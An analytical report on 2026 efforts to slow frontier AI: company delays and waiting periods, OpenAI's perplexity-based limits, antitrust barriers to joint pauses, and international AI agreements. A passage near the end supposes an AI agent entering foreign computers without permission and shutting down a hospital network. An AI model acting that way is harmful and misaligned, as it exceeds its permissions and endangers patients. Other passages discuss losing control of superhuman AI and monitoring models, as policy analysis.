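On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that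 he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 11 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models.

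Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. The release pause is to last until the company is better at spotting misuse. Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and it announced that more than 100 others would follow, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. It said the delay had helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

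Outsiders can confirm little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even this critic believes the company postponed something. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models on 9 November.

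Investors did not seem to see the delay as a serious loss, though the evidence for this is weak. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

### The fourteen-day wait

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

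Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 13 weeks and normally starts using each one immediately to help build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 15 weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lengthen it to at most 22 to 26 weeks. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The wait would also give people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor.

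An evaluator inside the company could check records of what the new model did during the fortnight. The exemption is harder to police because a better way of training models to follow instructions, for example, may make them both safer and more useful, and Anthropic decides whether to classify that work as research on safety or on usefulness.

Three of Amodei's principles for a law would give legal force to measures like those in the Accord. Developers would have to assess the risks of the models they sell, submit to testing by government agencies or organisations those agencies license, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two principles would limit development. One is the waiting period, which a qualified agency could extend. The other would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

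### OpenAI's proposed limits

The same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it was too far beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman wanted the test for the first threshold to be whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

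To set thresholds, developers need a common measure of capability. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually follow had received the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the log-perplexity is

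L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N.

Perplexity is e^L when the logarithms are natural. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower values mean better predictions. The table uses the levels that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* takes from Pachocki's essay, and converts them into probabilities assuming natural logarithms.

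| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test text | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities reported or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

Mint's *Explained* lists the difficulties Pachocki acknowledged in comparing models. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, so their scores are not directly comparable. They may also split text into tokens differently. Suppose company A splits a passage into 200 tokens and scores 0.90, while company B splits it into 250 and scores 0.72. Multiplying score by tokens gives 180 for both, so the two models predict the passage equally well, although B's lower score makes it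 look far better. Dividing these totals by the number of letters would solve that problem, but the companies would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on. Pachocki believes developers can find ways to compare their models if they aim for transparency.

Perplexity also does not measure progress made after pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity either. Near that minimum, small reductions would bring large gains in ability, so thresholds would have to be closer together. Mowshowitz nevertheless considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,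 2026).

Publishing those figures was a real concession, but it was the only new step OpenAI took here. The limits are still a proposal, and Altman himself called them "a high-level idea". The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date. He mentioned a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning as one possible milestone, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) says the proposal does not settle how to measure success or who would verify it. If the companies chose a limit far beyond their current models, the agreement would require little of them until one of them came near it.

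### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news and commentary. If that count is right, Google used the autumn to strengthen its position. Both companies had signed the Accord, and Google's releases did not break any promise in it.

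In August PYMNTS contrasted Meta's speed with OpenAI's pause, but in September Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay and SpaceXAI signed the Accord, but neither action committed SpaceXAI to any delay.

### Critics and the companies' replies

Some critics see the calls for a slowdown as regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to their advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues in the Freedom Bunker article that leading developers can afford many lawyers and would write rules that keep others out. He adds that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

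Critics can also cite a draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In his November essay, Amodei instead wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had obeyed the law. This would expose Anthropic itself to stricter rules and lawsuits, so capture is a less convincing explanation of his current proposals. That exposure doesn't answer Le Pogam's point about small competitors or the one about officials.

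Others object that the companies should not set the pace at all. Until a legislature acts, the companies do set it, and Anthropic itself decides when its delay has achieved enough. Amodei largely accepts the criticism. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he presents the voluntary steps as a start towards a law. Altman likewise said society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

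People who want a ban on superintelligence think slowing down is not enough, because the companies would still build it later. Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they can't. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident of either, and asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. OpenAI responded to the same worry by saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say so. Neither company has said what evidence would make it stop permanently.

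The last objection is that slowing down helps China. Amodei's answer is to keep the export controls on chips, and he supports three bills before Congress that would tighten them. He also welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would let American developers slow down more without losing it. But in September Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety work, and by his own estimate American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. They could not gain that much time and stay ahead unless chip controls widened the lead or Chinese developers slowed down too.

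## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that developers could face an antitrust suit if they agreed to limit the speed of progress. Six days later, customers of four AI companies filed one. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to restrain themselves, so it is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown in the United States, where most leading developers are based.

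### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff must prove an agreement. A company that slows down on its own does not violate section 1, and neither do several companies that each slow down after watching the others. Tacit restraint in pricing is lawful for the same reason, even when customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

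Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the parties' reasons for making them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Anyone who loses money through an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss.

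A joint pause looks like a limit on output. If competitors agreed on a 14-day wait like the one Anthropic adopted, a company that trains four frontier models a year might produce only about three and a half. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) therefore thinks a court might condemn a pause per se. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily treat output limits this way.

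In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the US Supreme Court made an exception to the rule that agreements between competitors to limit output are automatically illegal. It weighed the college sports association's limits on televised football under the rule of reason, because teams cannot run a league without agreeing on some things. It still struck the limits down. AI developers would have trouble using the same exception, since they already make their products without a joint pause.

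In 1969 the Justice Department also challenged an alleged agreement to delay a technology, accusing the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not distinguish between agreeing to delay a safeguard, as the carmakers allegedly did, and agreeing to delay a product that needs safeguards, as AI developers would.

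### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheaper and worse work, and that people might die if a bridge or building failed. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally gives better results, and the Court would not let an industry argue that competition in its own field was bad for the public.

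The ruling applies even under the rule of reason, so if the developers escaped per se treatment, they would still have to show that a pause helps competition. They might argue that it lets customers trust and compare products they would otherwise avoid. That argument works well for shared safety tests but less well for a halt, which leaves customers with fewer new products to compare.

Felstead sees some merit in treating AI differently, because a disaster would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. But most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer either, and the Court still refused to consider their safety. The difference is mainly one of scale, and a judge who found it decisive would be making new law.

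### Three ways to pause

Alaga and Schuett proposed several versions of a coordinated pausing scheme in 2023, and versions with stronger commitments carry more legal risk.

| Design | Is there an agreement between competitors? | Legal risk | Weakness as a restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses by its own decision | No | Low | Rivals can carry on |
| A shared auditor tests models and triggers pauses | Probably | Uncertain | Companies without a contract can carry on |
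| The companies agree directly, with penalties | Yes | High | A company may prefer to pay the penalty |

With a shared auditor, each company signs a contract only with the auditor, but this may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 2015 a federal appeals court held Apple liable for organising a conspiracy among five publishers to raise the price of e-books, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. A developer that gives an auditor the power to stop its work probably does so because it expects its rivals to do the same, and a court could infer an agreement among them from that expectation. Felstead still considers a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement, because an independent auditor that stops work only after a failed test has less opportunity to protect the companies' profits.

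He also identifies a problem with all the stronger versions. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

This argument is convincing for commitments and penalties, which hardly make sense without an agreement, but less so for verification. Each company could admit evaluators for its own reasons and let them publish their findings. Its rivals could read the reports and decide for themselves whether to keep going. In the model of repeated restraint, fast detection and the other side's expected response can sustain cooperation without a contract.

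A developer that publicly offers to pause if its rivals do, and then pauses when they do, would be taking a legal risk. Its conduct would be similar to that in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), where a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on rival cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could form a conspiracy by going along with the plan, even if they had never discussed it with each other. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has also acted against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used an investor call to signal terms on which the company would stop a price war.

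Proving that an agreement exists also does not settle whether it is illegal. If a court applied the rule of reason, some of the features Felstead lists could help the developers justify the agreement, even though precise terms make it easier to prove. A vague understanding to go slower is harder to defend than a pause that starts after a defined test result, covers only similar models and ends when an outsider confirms a repair.

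### Steel and cars

Companies have restrained themselves at a government's request before. In the late 1960s, American steelmakers wanted protection from imports, and Congress was considering quotas. The State Department instead persuaded Japanese and European steelmakers to limit their shipments to the United States. The steelmakers sent the Secretary of State letters stating their limits, which began with 1969, and in 1972 they extended them for three more years.

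Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, sued the government and the steelmakers. It first claimed a violation of the Sherman Act, then dropped that claim and argued that the executive had bypassed the procedures Congress had set for limiting imports. In 1973 the trial judge allowed the government to seek promises to limit imports but declared that the executive had no power to exempt those promises from antitrust law. In 1974, in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger*, the appeals court agreed that the government could ask for the limits, partly because nobody could enforce them. It set aside the judge's statement about antitrust law because the Sherman Act claim was no longer in the case.

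The steelmakers had no clear answer until Congress passed the Trade Act of 1974. The Act protected them from antitrust penalties for limits they had adopted at the State Department's request, provided that the limits ended by 1 January 1975. President Ford signed the Act two days after that date, so it protected only past conduct.

Under American pressure, the Japanese government announced on 1 May 1981 that it would limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million in the first year. The trade ministry gave each company a maximum and was ready to require export licences if companies exceeded it. Within a week, the American Attorney General wrote to the Japanese ambassador that American courts would probably regard the companies as acting under their own government's orders, which companies can use as a defence in American antitrust cases. The limits lasted in some form until 1994.

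The car limits were a case of national implementation, in which Japan agreed to the limits voluntarily but made them mandatory for firms such as Toyota. The steelmakers had only made promises. The steel case suggests that an American official can invite competitors to restrain themselves but cannot protect them from a lawsuit. The car case shows that competitors are much safer when a government orders the restraint. The Attorney General's letter gave only the Justice Department's opinion of what the Japanese orders meant under American law. It did not create that protection and could not bind a court.

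The White House Accord is closer to the steel letters. It creates little antitrust risk by itself because it does not limit output. But if the companies used its regular meetings to agree not to start a training run before a certain date, President Trump's signature would probably not protect them.

### The lawsuit of 18 September

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) says the alleged agreement took shape mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)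 adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the employees' July statement, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together, so the July statement, which asked for government support, may be weak evidence.

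Public agreement with an essay also falls short of a promise to slow down, and none of the replies set a date or a limit. The plaintiffs may get more help from a statement that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, made three days before they sued. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports him saying that the three companies had been in contact about safety for several weeks. That shows they were talking, but not that they discussed their pace.

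The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Suppose that 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and that an illegal slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5 per cent for two months. They would have lost $40 million, and the companies would owe triple that, $120 million. But nobody knows what a model that never appeared would have been worth to them. Google released several models that autumn, and Anthropic described its delay as its own decision. The companies' best defence may be that any agreement required so little that it changed nothing, although that would weaken the case of those who have praised it.

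The only rulings reported in the case by early December were on procedure, and none addressed whether the alleged agreement would violate the Sherman Act. In October SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026). The judge refused to separate the company from the case, according to a report published on 16 November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

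Another lawsuit asks for nearly the opposite. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that four non-profit groups asked a California court in November to stop these four companies and Meta from developing or releasing new models. If a judge ordered that, the companies would all stop because of a court order, not an agreement with each other.

### Ways to get legal cover

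Felstead set out several remedies in an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). They differ most in whom they stop from suing. A promise by the Justice Department, for example, leaves subscribers free to sue.

| Route | Who grants it | Whose lawsuits it guards against | Could it cover a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Mainly the department's own | Yes, if the department accepts the plan |
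| Guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Mainly those of the two agencies | So far it covers only sharing information |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president or a delegated official, after a finding by the Attorney General | Federal, state and private | Untested |
| Statute | Congress | Whichever the law names | Yes |

Companies can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan they have not yet carried out. The department can change its position later, but a letter about a 14-day wait would at least show how it views such a rule. The companies would have to disclose their plan, and the reply might take longer than 14 days.

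Guidance from the antitrust agencies would apply to all companies. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signature of a malicious program. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered technical threats, not prices, output or business plans. The same reasoning would let one AI developer warn another about a dangerous flaw, but would not let them agree on when to release their next models. Courts may find guidance persuasive but do not have to follow it.

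The two agencies are also rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They issued the last version in 2000 and withdrew it in December 2024. Felstead reports that several submitters asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. He wants the new guidelines to specify when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason.

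The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It allows officials to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to help national defence, a term that also covers emergency preparedness. The Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive agreement, or none at all, would not reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records. A company that follows the agreement has a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Such agreements normally help companies produce or deliver more, so using one to slow production would be new, and a court might question it. Using one this way would also require the support of an administration that has rejected calls for regulation.

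Congress could remove the antitrust problem most completely. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests extending it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent process with a time limit. Alternatively, a law could require every developer to stop at a certain capability. The companies would then be following a mandate and would need no exemption.

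The proposals in Congress have been narrower. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, also support legislation to protect cooperation on security. A right to exchange warnings would help developers decide when to slow down, but it would not by itself allow them to agree to do so.

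Protection from antitrust liability would not remove the other legal risks of an agreement to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, written for companies considering such an agreement, also lists trade secrets, export controls, state AI laws and directors' duties to shareholders.

### Why enforcers are doubtful

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. He thought regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that the large developers would use it to keep out challengers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, considered existing laws sufficient to deal with dangerous products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

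Others think the companies already have what they are asking for. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern. In mid-September he said that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have approached other offices, or done so at another time.

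The developers disagree too. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Lehane compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines.

Most antitrust experts who answered questions for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so their answers are only a rough indication of expert opinion. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent the agencies from accepting safety as a justification for reducing competition, even in guidance.

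The enforcers have a good case on testing and warnings. But Kanter's advice does not help a company that fears losing its lead if it slows down alone, and exchanging warnings would not remove that fear. The suspicion of moats is also reasonable, since a joint slowdown could protect the leaders from one another while they collected money from existing models. A cap on only the most capable models would do little to protect them from smaller competitors, who could still catch up. Rules that required every newcomer to pay for the same audits would protect the leaders more.

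### Europe

An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

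The same article permits a restriction if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the Commission accepted an agreement by washing-machine makers with more than 90 per cent of the European market to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It counted reduced pollution as a benefit, as well as savings on electricity bills. Safety therefore seems more likely to count as a benefit under European law than under American law, although the Commission has since insisted that consumers harmed by a restriction should be compensated. AI developers would have to explain why safeguards adopted by each firm separately were not enough, and a short wait after each new model would be more likely to qualify than an open-ended halt.

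## What governments have agreed about AI without a treaty

A national law could require developers to slow down without needing an antitrust exemption, but it would not bind competitors abroad. Since 2023 governments have met about AI in two largely separate series of summits, one on military uses and one on the most capable general-purpose systems. They have signed many declarations but no treaty limiting how capable AI may become.

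### Military AI

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to use military AI responsibly and to keep discussing it. The organisers had not invited Russia.

At the same summit the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It asks governments to review new systems for compliance with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, define what each system is for, test it for that purpose and train the people who use it. Governments should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each government decides how to carry out these measures, and nobody checks whether it has done so. More than 50 governments, most of them American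 allies and partners, have endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India have not. The Pentagon already had similar rules for autonomous weapons, so the declaration required little change from the United States.

The REAIM texts became more specific while their support shrank. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a text that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each wanted responsible limits but feared that its adversaries would restrict themselves less.

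Neither Washington nor Beijing explained its refusals in detail. The American refusal followed a change of president and a period of strained relations with Europe. China has long preferred to negotiate at the United Nations. Its foreign ministry repeated in September 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That November, China and the Netherlands, a REAIM founder, issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN (Elbalad News, 2026).

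### Two understandings between presidents

In Lima on 16 November 2024, two months after China declined to sign the Seoul text, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this affirmation in their accounts of the meeting, so China probably had not objected to the idea itself in Seoul. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

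The statement covers the decision to launch but not the advice that leads to it. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president has six minutes to approve it. A human makes the decision, as the statement requires, but has little chance to check the system's advice. The statement also does not define control or provide a way to check compliance, and Russia did not join it. Inspection would be difficult in any case, because a state that showed a rival its nuclear command software might reveal how to attack it.

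Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi calling for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning weapons.

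Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not said whether a commander must approve each strike or can approve a whole operation at once. If one approval can cover a week of attacks that software selects, the understanding permits most of what armies are likely to want. The understanding covers many more situations than the Lima statement, but the evidence that both sides accepted it is weaker.

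### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits on general AI began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. There, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU declared that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. They also supported an international scientific report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the risks.

In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work out the thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. This was the closest the summits came to a limit, and China did not sign. The next declaration, in Paris in February 2025, set no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Almost 90 countries and organisations, including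 the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which was mainly about sharing the benefits of AI.

Technical cooperation continued in a smaller group. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after Bletchley, and in November 2024 ten such bodies, from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and elsewhere, formed an international network. China is not a member. The network's staff have tested models together, for example to see whether results hold in different languages. This work gives governments a common way to measure models, which any later limit would need, but the network cannot stop a model's release. Its members also have unequal resources. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

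### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. They tried again in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. According to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the talks.

After the presidents met in Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and says the exchange will be "in November". The texts are otherwise nearly identical, and neither mentions a limit on development.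 Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the dialogue would cover testing methods and a direct channel for alerts (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But as of 17 November the public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round. By early December no result was public, and it was unclear whether the meeting had taken place.

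In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains that before the channel can work, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree which incidents to pass on. He suggests that one trigger might be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Suppose an American company's agent shuts down a hospital network in Chengdu. If the company tells Washington within hours, Washington can tell Beijing that it was an accident before anyone retaliates. Without a duty to report, the company might not tell Washington in time.

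### The British proposal

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can see when it goes wrong and step in.
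- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The text sets no limit on capability or speed, but its first guardrail would be very restrictive if governments applied it literally. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had just written to Burnham that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. If developers had to prove they could control a more powerful system before building it, they would have to stop for now. A government that wanted to sign without slowing anyone down would therefore ask for a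 weaker reading, such as a duty to monitor the system.

The institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Britain will host a leaders' summit in November 2027, but Burnham conceded that the world needs to move faster than that (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He also needs American consent. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he had also said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

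| Arrangement | Have both the US and China joined? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Only the US | States principles |
| REAIM texts, 2023 to 2026 | Both in 2023 only | State principles |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Yes | Restricts the use of AI in nuclear decisions |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Yes, according to Washington | Would restrict autonomous military operations |
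| AI summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | Both in 2023 and 2026 | State principles |
| Network of AI institutes, 2024 | Only the US | Exchanges methods and test results |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | Yes | Would exchange information |
| Manchester Compact | Still a proposal | Would mainly require openness and outside checks |

The two restrictions cover acts that neither government is known to have planned, so on present evidence they are shallow. Nothing in the table limits the training of a more capable model.

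### What a joint limit would have to verify

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train any model. Each would want to know where the other's large computing clusters were, how many AI chips it had and how it was using them.

Large clusters are the easiest to find. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so a run at the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

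| Chips used | Length of the run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 42 megawatts |
| 3,000 | 965 days | 4 megawatts |

Satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of the largest sites, and Epoch AI already estimates the size of many data centres from satellite images and public permits. A four-megawatt site looks like any other data centre, but a cheat who used one would need more than two and a half years to train the model. If better training methods cut the necessary computation by two-thirds each year, however, after two years about 3,350 chips could produce an equally capable model in 96 days. A limit on the number of calculations would have to fall over time to have the same effect.

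Counting new chips is feasible because inspectors could record each serial number at the few factories that make them. Existing chips are harder to count because Huawei's output is disputed and estimates of the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 differ by hundreds of thousands. 30,000 H100s can complete a run at the limit in about three months, so the difference between the smuggling estimates alone could be enough chips for several undetected runs.

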